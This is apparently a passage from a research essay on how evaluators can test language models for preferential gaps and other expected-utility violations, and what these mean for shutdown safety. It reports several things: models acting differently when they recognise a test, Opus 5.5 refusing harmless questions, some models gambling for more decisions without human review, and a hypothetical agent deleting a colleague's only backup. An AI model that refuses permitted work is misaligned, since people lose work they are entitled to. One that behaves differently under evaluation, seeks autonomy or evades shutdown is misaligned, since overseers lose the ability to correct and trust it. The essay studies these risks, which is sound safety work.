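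This filter catches only suspicions that the model writes down. A stronger check is to put the same choice inside an ordinary task, without labelled options or listed probabilities, and compare the answers. Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can also try to suppress its awareness of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used this method to restore its usual behaviour during a test.

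### Testing for a gap

Suppose a model chooses A over B in 50 of 100 trials, with the order balanced and no sign of the problems above. The evaluator adds $1 to A and runs another 100 trials. If the model now chooses A 98 times, it was probably indifferent between the original options. If it chooses A 52 times, the dollar made no visible difference, which suggests a preferential gap.

But a noisy maximiser could also produce the 52. Imagine an agent that values A and B equally but makes mistakes, and makes fewer of them when one option is much better. With $x added to A, it chooses A with probability

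1/(1 + e^(−0.08x)),

which is 52% for $1. The table compares this agent with one that is indifferent and makes few mistakes, and with one whose gap is wider than $50.

| Choice | Agent with a gap | Indifferent agent | Noisy maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 50% choose A | 50% | 50% |
| A + $1 or B | about 50% | 98% | 52% |
| A + $10 or B | about 50% | nearly 100% | 69% |
| A + $25 or B | about 50% | nearly 100% | 88% |
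| A + $50 or B | about 50% | nearly 100% | 98% |
| A + $1 or A | 98% choose A + $1 | 98% | 52% |

Larger improvements can distinguish the two agents when a single dollar can't, and they require far fewer trials. An evaluator would need almost 10,000 trials of each question to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 52% from one of 50% at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 100 of each to tell 69% from 50%.

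The last row is a useful shortcut, because an agent with a gap still prefers the extra dollar, while this noisy maximiser hardly responds to it. However, a different maximiser could pass this test if it misjudges A and A + $1 by the same amount, because it would compare those two accurately while still making mistakes about B. Its choices between the improved A and B would still shift steadily as the improvement grew, so the evaluator also needs the rows in between.

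An evaluator should also test an improved B and slightly worse versions of each option, because 50 choices out of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%. A large enough improvement to B will close an ordinary gap, and the point where the agent starts choosing B more often shows how wide the gap is. A POST-agent's gap between run lengths should never close, so a test of one should include very large improvements.

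The totals can still mislead if they combine different prompts. A model that consistently chooses A under half the wordings and B under the other half also scores 50. The evaluator therefore has to check whether the model's choices vary when the same prompt is repeated.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the published test most similar to this one in *Incoherent Values?*. They took statements describing outcomes and wrote six variants of each, making the outcome gradually better or worse. To check that each step was an improvement, they had another model compare and rank the versions, which left 100 of the 146 "ladders". The models under test then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, with the order reversed in half the trials.

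A better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same statement. On average, only 59.5% of the models' seven-step curves met this condition, even though the models chose the better version 97.3% of the time when comparing two versions directly. So the models could recognise the improvements, but their choices were often inconsistent when they compared the versions with another statement.

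This strict measure can't identify gaps, though. An agent with a perfect gap would have a true win rate of 50% at all seven steps. With 20 independent choices at each step, chance dips in the observed win rate would make it fail about 99.8% of the time. Such dips probably explain little of what Ajayi and colleagues found, because they set the temperature to zero and most of the models' choices were decisive. But anyone adapting their method to look for gaps would need to treat a flat curve differently from a jagged one.

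They also checked whether the steps affected the AI models' choices. They fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this 200 times with the step labels shuffled. For about 95% of ladders, the real labels predicted choices better than the shuffled ones, so the AI models weren't just answering at random.

### Which outcomes count?

Even a reliable pattern of choices doesn't violate expected utility theory if whole histories count as outcomes, because a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it does and 0 to the rest. This removes even the gap in the example above. If "A on trial 37" and "A on trial 38" are separate outcomes, no two trials offer the same choice, so the answers can't conflict. But this function only restates the choices the agent made, so it doesn't help predict trial 101.

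One way to justify a list of outcomes is to fit utilities to some of the agent's choices and see how well they predict the others. If splitting an outcome in two improves those predictions, the agent probably responds to the difference. If the split only makes the choices used for fitting look consistent, the evaluator has no reason to accept it.

The evaluator can also test a suspected difference directly. For example, to check whether regret explains a model's Allais choices, the evaluator could have the model choose for a person who will never learn what the other bet was. If the pattern stays the same, regret is probably not the explanation. Changing the date or the trial number should not change the choices. If it does, the original list left out something that matters.

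The evaluator can start the list from the purpose of the test. For an agent trained on coins and shutdown times, the list should include at least those two, because training rewarded the agent for how it handled them and the safety argument depends on them. After collecting the agent's answers, the evaluator should also report whether the violation remains under any finer list that someone has a good reason to propose.

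Even after fixing the outcomes, an evaluator may not know which axiom failed. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that most theorists read Allais's pattern as a violation of independence, but the philosopher Isaac Levi explained it by dropping the assumption that people can compare every pair of options. These readings have very different implications for safety. The two Allais choices alone can't distinguish them, but adding small improvements to the bets would help.

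### What statistical tests can certify

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes three tests that need no answer key. Each relies on a theorem that choices meet a certain condition if and only if some objective could have produced them.

| What the model provides | What a pass guarantees | How the test measures failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for related events | Some consistent set of probabilities fits the answers | The sure profit, per dollar staked, from betting against the model |
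| Purchases at different prices | Some utility function over the goods fits the purchases | How far budgets must shrink before the conflict disappears |
| Investments that pay off in different circumstances | One set of beliefs and one utility function, with no taste for risk, fit the investments | How large a difference between payoffs one must ignore before the conflict disappears |

For example, suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%, which add up to 10 points more than 100%. If the model trades at those probabilities, someone can sell it two bets that each pay 50 cents, one on rain for 30 cents and one on no rain for 25 cents. The seller collects 55 cents and pays out 50, making 5 cents whatever the weather.

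In the shopping test, suppose a model has $10. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, it buys two apples and four loaves. When the prices swap, it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost $8, so its choices conflict. The conflict disappears once budgets shrink by 20%, which gives a score of 0.8 on an index where 1 means no conflict.

If a model passes, no further test of the same answers can show it to be irrational in the relevant sense. But it could still fail on new questions, and it is likely to pass if the test uses only a few easy budgets. Andrews also stresses that the objective behind consistent choices may be terrible. He recommends giving the model one fixed role in each batch of questions, since there is no reason to expect its choices to be consistent across different roles.

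A failure is harder to interpret. The shopper might have cyclic preferences, or it might have no preference between the two baskets, even after one gains a little extra food. An agent can also fail the investment test because it enjoys risk or dislikes unknown probabilities. Andrews would count inconsistencies between paraphrases as failures too. That makes sense if the aim is to train them away, but an evaluator who wants to know what an agent prefers should report them separately. Andrews found no published use of the investment test, or a related one, on language models' choices.

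Helzner measures noise directly. In his model, an agent chooses option r with probability

e^(α·V(r)) / Σ e^(α·V(j)),

where V is expected utility, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and the sum covers every option on the menu. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option.

Helzner applied this to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 300 choices at each of five temperatures. On gambles involving urns, GPT-4o's estimated α fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to about 52 at 1.5. If two options differ by 0.02 in expected utility, this drop means GPT-4o would choose the better one about 74% of the time instead of 90%. Claude showed no clear trend, but Helzner calculated that on one of Claude's two tasks, the study could have reliably detected a trend only if α fell by about half between temperatures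 0 and 1.

These estimates support comparisons within one experimental design, such as between temperatures, but they don't measure how rational a model is in general. The data also don't separate beliefs from utilities well, so an agent that dislikes unknown odds can look like one with pessimistic beliefs or one that makes many mistakes. Helzner's framework excludes incomparable options.

An evaluator who used it on an agent with a gap could therefore mistake the gap for noise. In the earlier example, the agent chose A over B 50% of the time, A + $1 over B 52%, and A + $1 over A 98%. With equal numbers of these choices, the best fit using a single noise level gives about 33%, 69% and 81%. The poor fit is a useful clue, but an evaluator who looked only at α would miss it.

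### Do these preferences affect anything else?

A utility function can fit a model's answers well and still have little influence on its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and policies, and fitted a set of utilities to each model's choices on each subject, 28 sets in all. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and no set scored below 0.889.

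Zhou and Ackerman then offered the outcomes as prizes. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. They did each task twice, once for an outcome they had ranked highly and once for one they had ranked low. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of work in both orders without seeing the prizes.

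| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the work written under the first condition | Combinations of model and task with a clear effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize or low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea to make an effort or no plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The prizes made no detectable difference, although the models could clearly do better work when told to try harder. The models did take the sponsor into account. When the prize would fund something harmful, the judges preferred their work to work written with no prize on offer only 40.5% of the time.

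One explanation is that the fitted utilities describe only how models answer questionnaires. Another is that developers have trained these models to do good work whatever the reward. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor was real. Zhou and Ackerman's result fits all three explanations, but if any of them is right, a consistent set of answers is poor evidence that a model will work harder, or take risks, to get what it ranks highest.

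The same caution applies to violations. For instance, cyclic preferences among hypothetical prizes don't show that a model will accept losses to trade in circles. To find out, the evaluator has to give the model a task in which acting on those preferences means giving something up.

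## Do violations fade as language models become more capable?

If the threat of exploitation pushes AI systems towards expected utility theory, more capable models should violate it less. Several studies comparing models of different sizes and ages suggest, on the whole, that preference cycles are rare in the larger models and that reasoning makes choices more consistent. But exploitation is only one possible cause of this trend, and some of the studies measured something other than violations.

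### Early evidence pointed both ways

In 2024, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that language models can never be ideally rational. A language model chooses words according to how likely they are to come next. Goldstein argued that these likelihoods can't always match the value of the actions the words describe, so some of the model's choices must form a cycle. A low rate of cycles in a test doesn't refute this argument, because it is about what is possible in principle. But the argument applies less well to newer reasoning models, which often work out the value of each option in writing before they choose, than to models that answer immediately.

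*Utility Engineering*, which first appeared in February 2025, found that more capable models choose more consistently. It measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 23 models chose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a ceramic coffee mug to stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They faced each pair 20 times, with the order reversed in half the trials.

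As MMLU scores rose, a fitted set of utilities became better at predicting choices that hadn't been used to fit it (a correlation of 0.76). For GPT-4o the accuracy was 92%, compared with about 50% for a simulated model that answered at random. The value that models placed on a gamble also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. Cycles became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models. (The paper gives the logarithm of GPT-4o's rate as −1.61, which would mean about 2.5% if the base is 10.)

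In the same paper, larger models were less willing to accept large changes to their future preferences, which is closer to what the danger argument predicts. But these are stated preferences, which may not match how the models act.

The evidence on completeness is weaker. *Utility Engineering* treats decisiveness as a sign of completeness, and GPT-4o was much more decisive than the random model. But an agent trained to have no preference between some pairs of options would choose between them at random, so it would look less complete however capable it was. A good overall fit can also hide local inconsistencies, like those that Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found.

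*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, seemed to show the opposite trend for preferences. It tested twelve models on sixteen questions that psychologists had designed to expose human biases, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like (here, irrational) answers to four of the six preference questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. Larger models did better on beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five correctly.

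In the first part of one preference question, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for sure and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first part and gamble in the second. No utility function over final amounts of money can produce that pattern, although one that treated losses as separate outcomes could.

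*Utility Engineering* and Bini and colleagues tested models from roughly the same period, so their results probably differ because they asked different questions. Bini and colleagues used well-known questions that people reliably get wrong, and a larger model may have memorised more of people's usual answers. They also suspect that training on human feedback, which rewards answers people like, is part of the cause. Their paper came out in January 2026, but its models date from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 era. Telling those models to act as rational investors who use expected utility theory made only a modest difference. More recent reasoning models often maximise expected payoffs without being told to.

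### Quick answers and reasoned ones

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) tests how twelve models choose between investments when they can't reason first. Each model had to answer with a single token, "A" or "B". The table compares larger and smaller models from the same developer. The middle column gives the share of three-way comparisons without a cycle, counting only those where the first two choices already implied a ranking. A model answering at random would therefore pass half the time. The last column measures whether the odds of choosing one investment over another stay the same when a third, worse than both, is added, with 1 meaning no change.

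| Smaller model → larger model | Comparisons without a cycle | Stability when a worse third option appears |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B → 14B | 95.7% → 98.3% | 0.64 → 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 99.4% → 100% | 0.92 → 0.76 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 100% → 100% | 0.59 → 0.30 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku → Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 85.7% → 100% | 0.50 → 0.50 |

Cycles were rare even without reasoning, and the larger model in each pair did at least as well as the smaller one. Larger models score lower in the last column, but this may not mean they are less consistent, because the measure heavily penalises tiny shifts in a decisive model's preferences. If a worse third option lowered a model's relative preference for its favourite from 99.995% to 99.97%, the model would score only 0.29, even though its choice would hardly ever change. The property being measured also differs from the independence axiom, which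 concerns mixing gambles with a third prize, not adding an option to the menu.

All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another has an expected return of 13% with a standard deviation of 40%. The fitted utilities imply that Qwen 3 8B would choose the riskier investment and Ministral 3 8B the safer one. Each set of utilities obeys expected utility theory, so differences in risk aversion don't show that one model is less consistent than another.

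Tak and colleagues found that models from several families complied with the four axioms more often when they produced "thinking" text before answering. Without it, models often failed even basic tests. The small reasoning model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure payment to the gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average. It also showed little sign of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

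The same model strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. This may not be a violation, because Tak and colleagues matched the expected values by assuming the unknown odds were even. An expected-utility maximiser that made the same assumption would be indifferent, and could always choose the known odds. A better test would be whether the model gave up money for known odds even when it could choose which side of the unknown gamble to bet on. Prompts and internal interventions that induced emotions also modestly lowered compliance with the axioms, and stronger emotions lowered it more.

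*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and with an imaginary agent that always maximises its expected payoff. The frontier models fell into two groups. The choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the payoff maximiser's choices at 0.86 to 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5. People's choices had a correlation of 0.14, probably because the study used gambles on which people tend to depart from payoff maximisation.

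Ge and colleagues used open models to make a closer comparison. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like the reasoning models, while the ordinary version behaved like the conversational ones. They found the same pattern in two other model families and concluded that mathematical training was probably the key difference.

However, a consistent agent that dislikes risk would score badly when judged against a payoff maximiser. The study's measure of framing has a similar problem, because a model gets full marks only if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. If the loss version just changes the sign of every payoff, a risk-neutral agent will do this. It will prefer a 50% chance of $100 to a sure $40, and a sure loss of $40 to a 50% chance of losing $100. A consistently cautious agent may take the sure option both times and lose marks for it. Swapping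 the order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones, which is a clearer sign that the reasoning models are more consistent.

### Newer models move towards risk neutrality

The most detailed study of change over time is *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Models chose between a guaranteed number of tokens (an invented currency) and a coin toss for 20 tokens or none. The study raised the guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 and estimated the point at which each model switched to it. The toss is worth 10 tokens on average. Since the amounts rose in whole tokens, a risk-neutral model that gambles when offered 9 and accepts 10 has an estimated switching point of about 9.5.

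The switching points of OpenAI's full-size models moved steadily towards risk neutrality, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Those of the smaller versions moved less steadily. The "nano" models fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, then came within half a token of risk neutrality in GPT-5.6. Newer models' switching points also generally varied less across test formats.

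The higher switching points don't show that a violation has disappeared. GPT-4.1's figure would fit an agent that obeys expected utility theory and whose utility is roughly the number of tokens raised to the power of 0.71. It would also fit an agent that values every token equally but treats a 50% chance as a 38% chance, which violates independence. The gambles in the study all had even odds, so the results can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

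Changes caused by irrelevant details are better evidence of inconsistency, because no single set of utilities over tokens can explain why a model values the same gamble differently when the question is reworded. The table shows how much four recent models' answers varied, in tokens. The first row gives the standard deviation, and the other rows give the largest difference between switching points. For rewordings and added sentences, Mikaelson and colleagues left out the most variable fifth of the results.

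| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| An extra sentence that shouldn't matter | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

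Mikaelson and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models", but this seems to be a mistake. They define the figures in their table as amounts of variation, so higher numbers mean less stability, and Opus 5 has the highest number in every row.

Researchers compared older and newer models from seven families in 21 situations, some with bare tokens and some with realistic stories about subjects such as medicine, farming and computing power. They first measured each model's attitude to purely numerical gambles, then checked whether the situation changed it. The situation clearly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's attitude in 13 cases, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 and GPT-4o's in 10. For their successors, it did so in at most one, a decision about investing a pension fund. The trend wasn't universal, since the newer Llama and GLM models became more cautious on purely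 numerical gambles and responded more to the size and spread of the payoffs.

A model can choose differently depending on who benefits without violating expected utility theory. Kimi K3, for example, switched to the sure amount once it reached 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself, and 7.76 when choosing for a person. Tokens for a person and tokens for a model are different outcomes, and an agent can reasonably be more careful with one than the other. A newer model that ignores who benefits is therefore more predictable but not necessarily more rational.

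### Larger payoffs bring caution back

A separate test used dollars and varied the size of the gamble. Each gamble was equally likely to pay half or one and a half times its average payoff. For example, a gamble worth $10 million on average paid either $5 million or $15 million. The prompt stated the average payoff, so errors in calculating it can't explain the results. The table shows how much of the average payoff each model would give up to avoid the gamble.

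| Model | Gamble worth $10 | Gamble worth $10 million | Sure amount it values as much as the $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | At most 4% from neutral | At most 4% from neutral | $9.6 million to $10.4 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% | About $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% | About $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% | About $8.5 million |
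| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% | About $7.6 million |

In this test, the two smaller open-weight models stayed close to risk neutral, while the four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. So the newest models don't maximise expected payoff in general, even though some of them do so almost perfectly when playing for 20 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the frontier models become more cautious. The models may have picked up the human habit of being more careful with larger sums, or safety training may have made them more careful when more is at stake.

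Growing caution is compatible with expected utility theory, because a utility function can curve more sharply at larger amounts. But it isn't the kind of caution Forethought wants developers to instil. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and α = 0.01 would accept about $5,000,069 in place of the $10 million gamble, barely more than the gamble's worse outcome. Even Claude Sonnet 5 would require about $7.6 million. No tested model shows any sign that its utility levels off at a sum people could cheaply pay.

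### Claude Opus 5 and 5.5

Opus 5 was the main exception to the trend among the frontier models. It was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen realistic stories, especially those about an AI's own autonomy or influence.

In one story, an AI chooses between making 14 out of every 100 decisions without human review and taking an even chance of making 80 or 10, which averages 45. Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14. It wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight could catch its mistakes. When the guaranteed option was 34 instead, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the average of 45 and took the gamble.

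Opus 5 may not have violated expected utility theory by turning down the higher expected number of decisions. If extra autonomy is worth little or nothing to an agent, or makes things worse, the guaranteed 14 decisions can have the higher expected utility. The two models that took the gamble behaved as if autonomy were something to accumulate. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of power-seeking, but the comparison shows that risk neutrality can be worrying if it comes from treating every number in a prompt as something good to have more of.

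Opus 5's instability when the stakes were only tokens is harder to interpret. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models answer consistently when one rule clearly applies. In stories where a bad result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, models' choices were far from maximising payoff, but rewording the prompt barely changed them. Rewording had a much larger effect in stories that didn't say how bad a low result would be. A model that treats a threshold as inviolable may be very stable and still violate continuity, like an agent that would give up anything to protect a file. Testing for this would require gambles with only a small chance of breaching the threshold, but the study used only even odds.

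Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5.5 out of their analysis because it refused so many questions. They describe it as showing extreme risk aversion, but refusing a question doesn't show a preference for the safer option. Opus 5.5 refused every question in which it was choosing for itself and the stakes were tokens, even when the tokens had no further consequences. It refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. Opus 5 never refused the same prompts. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reasons, and they seem to be reactions to wording, so they aren't evidence of a preferential gap either.

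### What is driving the trend?

All these studies compare already-trained models, or the same model under different instructions. None of them observed a model noticing a violation in its preferences and removing it, so they provide no direct support for self-modification as a route to consistency. The other two routes, training and replacement, could both have played a part, because developers trained each new model and released it to replace an older one.

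Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models are more stable because they increasingly calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. A calculation gives the same answer however someone phrases the question. In support of this, the early OpenAI models were closer to risk neutrality when they could explain their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together, since both make the calculation easier. Tak and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, because turning on reasoning made models more consistent without further training.

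Even the older models could usually calculate expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other language models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that didn't maximise expected value. Most of the models stated the expected value in at least 93% of these cases and seldom got it wrong. Older models more often let the details of the story override the number. Among choices that did maximise expected value, the share in which the model never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. So the newer models seem to differ from the older ones more in their willingness to act on the result than in their ability to calculate it. This evidence depends on written reasoning, which may not reflect how a model made its choice.

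Mathematical training is a plausible source of that willingness, given the paired models that Ge and colleagues tested. Such training would reward a model for finding the correct number, not for avoiding money pumps. If this is the cause, models are becoming more consistent for a different reason from the one given in the danger argument. However, models came closer to maximising payoffs when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for a mathematical one, which fits this account less well.

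Models may instead have become better at taking tests. A question with two labelled options, a 50% chance and a round number looks like an exercise with a correct answer, and a capable model may supply that answer even if it would choose differently elsewhere. When Ge and colleagues replaced stated probabilities with lists of past payoffs, every frontier model moved away from payoff maximisation. The change was modest for most of the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Models that had learned to handle a familiar format would behave this way, but the lists also made the calculation harder. Hiding an equally easy gamble inside an ordinary task would be a better test.

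Since all three explanations predict fewer violations on tests like these, the trend alone gives little reason to favour one of them. To test for self-repair, researchers would need a model that loses something it cares about because of a violation, remembers the loss and can change how it chooses later. They would also have to stop outside training during the test. If the model became consistent, they could check whether it had changed its preferences or just adopted a policy that avoided the loss.

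Developers can also push models away from the trend. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that fine-tuning moved Llama 3.1 8B close to each of two chosen levels of risk aversion, one of them almost neutral. So a general movement towards risk neutrality may be better evidence of what developers currently reward than of where capable agents must end up.

The trend also provides very little evidence about preferential gaps, on which the POST proposal depends. None of these studies tested for gaps by improving one option slightly, and nobody had trained the models to have them. We therefore can't infer from these models' fewer cycles and steadier answers whether a deliberately trained gap would survive further training.

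## What should an evaluator conclude from a violation?

Suppose a pattern of choices has passed the checks for noise. The model repeats it however the options are worded or ordered, and it still violates an axiom under every reasonable list of outcomes. Its implications for safety then depend first on which axiom it violates. The table gives a default interpretation of each kind of violation and a finding that should make an evaluator reconsider it.

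| Violation | Can someone exploit it? | Will it last? | What does it suggest about power-seeking? | What would change the reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential gap | Only if the agent forgets what it has turned down or doesn't look ahead | Unclear: the agent has no obvious reason to close it or to protect it | Less resistance to shutdown if the gap is between shutdown times; otherwise very little | The agent gives something up to get from one side to the other |
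| Cycle | Yes, unless the agent refuses trades it wants | Probably not, if training includes the losses | Very little | The model switches between several consistent rankings |
| Independence failure | Yes, but usually for small sums | Perhaps for a long time, since the losses are rare | Very little | Small improvements to the bets reveal a gap |
| Absolute (lexical) priority | It overpays to remove tiny risks | Possibly for a very long time | It depends what comes first: a task makes the agent harder to stop, a stop order makes it easier | The agent gives way once the risk is small enough |

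### Why the readings differ

An agent can keep a gap in its preferences without losing money or turning down anything it prefers, so the evaluator's main question is which options the gap lies between. The evaluator should also check that a reported failure of completeness is really a gap. For example, Tak and colleagues count a model as complete on a question if it picks the same option when the order of the options is reversed. A model that fails this test may just favour whichever option comes first.

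Cyclic preferences cost an agent money. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, who built money pumps that exploit such preferences in language models. But a model can seem to have cyclic preferences when it has a consistent ranking in each conversation and the ranking varies between conversations. Suppose it ranks A above B above C in a third of conversations, B above C above A in another third, and C above A above B in the rest. Over many conversations, it will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and C over A just as often, although it never holds a cyclic ranking.

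Language models' rankings seem to depend on context. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on choices between moral principles, varying the severity of the situations and the order of presentation to make twelve sets of choices per model. The choices within a set fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but no model's choices did so in all twelve of its sets. Only 8 sets met a stricter standard, which required the model to follow its ranking at least nine times in ten. An evaluator who finds a cycle should therefore put all three questions to the model in one conversation. If the cycle disappears, a dealer can exploit the model only by moving between conversations.

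An agent that violates independence usually loses little to exploitation, because a dealer has to time offers around the agent's gambles. The violation also doesn't make the agent easier to buy off, as the example of the risk-weighted agent showed. A cautious model doesn't necessarily violate independence, since the kind of caution that Forethought recommends is consistent with expected utility theory. The test's instructions matter too. Tak and colleagues told models to act as money-maximising agents in their tests of independence and continuity. A model that fails under those instructions is playing an assigned role badly, which reveals little about what it would choose without the role.

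No finite set of tests can show that an agent gives something absolute priority. If an agent pays 50 cents to remove a one-in-a-million risk to a file, and otherwise values money in the ordinary way, it must value the file at $500,000 or more. If it still pays when the risk is one in a billion, the minimum rises to $500 million. Each smaller risk it pays to remove raises the minimum, but a very large finite value can always explain the results. For most safety purposes the difference hardly matters, because an agent with either kind of preference will behave the same way at every risk it is likely to meet. It matters more whether the agent is protecting its task or its operators' ability to stop it.

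### Designed and accidental violations

A developer who trains a gap into an agent can predict where it should be and how wide, and the evaluator can test that prediction. Cullen and colleagues could also compare their agents with others they had trained in the same grids on an ordinary reward for coins, so it is reasonable to attribute the random choices to the special reward.

With an accidental gap, the evaluator has neither a prediction nor a comparison to rely on. The evaluator finds the gap by searching, often in one narrow set of questions, and doesn't know how far it extends. Nobody knows which part of training produced it, so nobody knows what would remove it. I would be reluctant to base any safety claim on such a gap, even if it happened to be in a useful place.

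What counts as a good result also depends on the agent's design. Thornley notes that POST-agents' preferences are complete in deployment, where every option could lead to the same set of run lengths. An evaluator therefore needs two tests. When the options have guaranteed run lengths, the agent should choose between them at random, even after one of them improves. When the options are realistic gambles, the agent should choose consistently and refuse to give up anything to change its chance of shutdown. Random choices in the second test would suggest that training had produced something other than POST.

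People have also proposed deliberate violations of axioms other than completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a lexicographic utility that violates continuity by giving shutdown commands absolute priority over every other task.

Such an agent could still behave oddly. If its top concern is to avoid missing a command, it could spend all its time checking its messages and never reach its second concern, because almost anything else it does might slightly change the chance of missing one. The evaluator should test for this as well as for obedience. The exact top concern also matters. An agent that gives absolute priority to obeying commands it receives might have a reason to prevent people from sending any, whereas one that gives priority to leaving people free to send commands would not.

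### Where the gap is

When an agent has a gap in its preferences between two options, it will sometimes choose each one. That may be acceptable when the options are a short run and a long run, but not when one of them is harming someone.

An agent that maintains a company's computers might have a preferential gap between freeing disk space by deleting old logs and freeing it by deleting a colleague's only backup. Even if it deletes the backup only 5% of the time, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 independent jobs is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. An evaluator who ran ten trials would have about a 60% chance of never seeing it happen.

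Small penalties wouldn't fix this. A one-cent penalty would be enough if the agent were exactly indifferent, but an agent with a gap would keep deleting backups until the penalty was large enough to close the gap. If the gap were as wide as the one POST requires, no penalty would work. A gap is more robust than indifference, which is useful when the agent is choosing between shutdown times but harmful here.

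"No preference about shutdown" is too vague for a safety report because it could describe either of two gaps with opposite implications. POST aims for a gap between being shut down early and being shut down late. A gap between obeying a shutdown order and evading it would mean that the agent sometimes evades it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that agents who care about people's preferences are unlikely to be indifferent between histories in which they do and don't try to avoid such orders. Finding no preference there is therefore a bad sign about how much the agent cares.

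Thornley mentions a suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that conditions like POST could be useful wherever people want an agent to have preferences within each of several contexts but not between them. For example, people might want an assistant that answers voters' questions to care about answering well whoever wins the election, but not about who wins. For each proposed gap in an agent's preferences, the evaluator can ask whether people would be content with the agent ending up on either side of it.

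### What a visible mistake reveals

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, is relevant to how capable an agent that violates expected utility theory is likely to be. His first example is a cycle like the academic's. A passenger pays for taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley, and ends up where they started with $150 less.

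In his second example, an agent with Allais preferences loses a cent or two. The agent has a 10% chance of $1 million and pays a cent to throw a switch that replaces it with a 9% chance of $5 million. Someone then rolls a ten-sided die. On anything but a nine, both gambles lose. On a nine, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the agent pays another cent to switch back. Whatever the roll, it would have done better to leave the switch alone.

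Yudkowsky argues that optimisation of almost any kind, whether by the agent, its programmers or its training, would remove violations of expected utility. If people can predict a violation in advance, predicting it must take little enough computation that a powerful agent could do it too. If the violation is large enough for people to care about, it probably hinders the agent enough to be worth removing. So a sufficiently optimised agent should look coherent to us.

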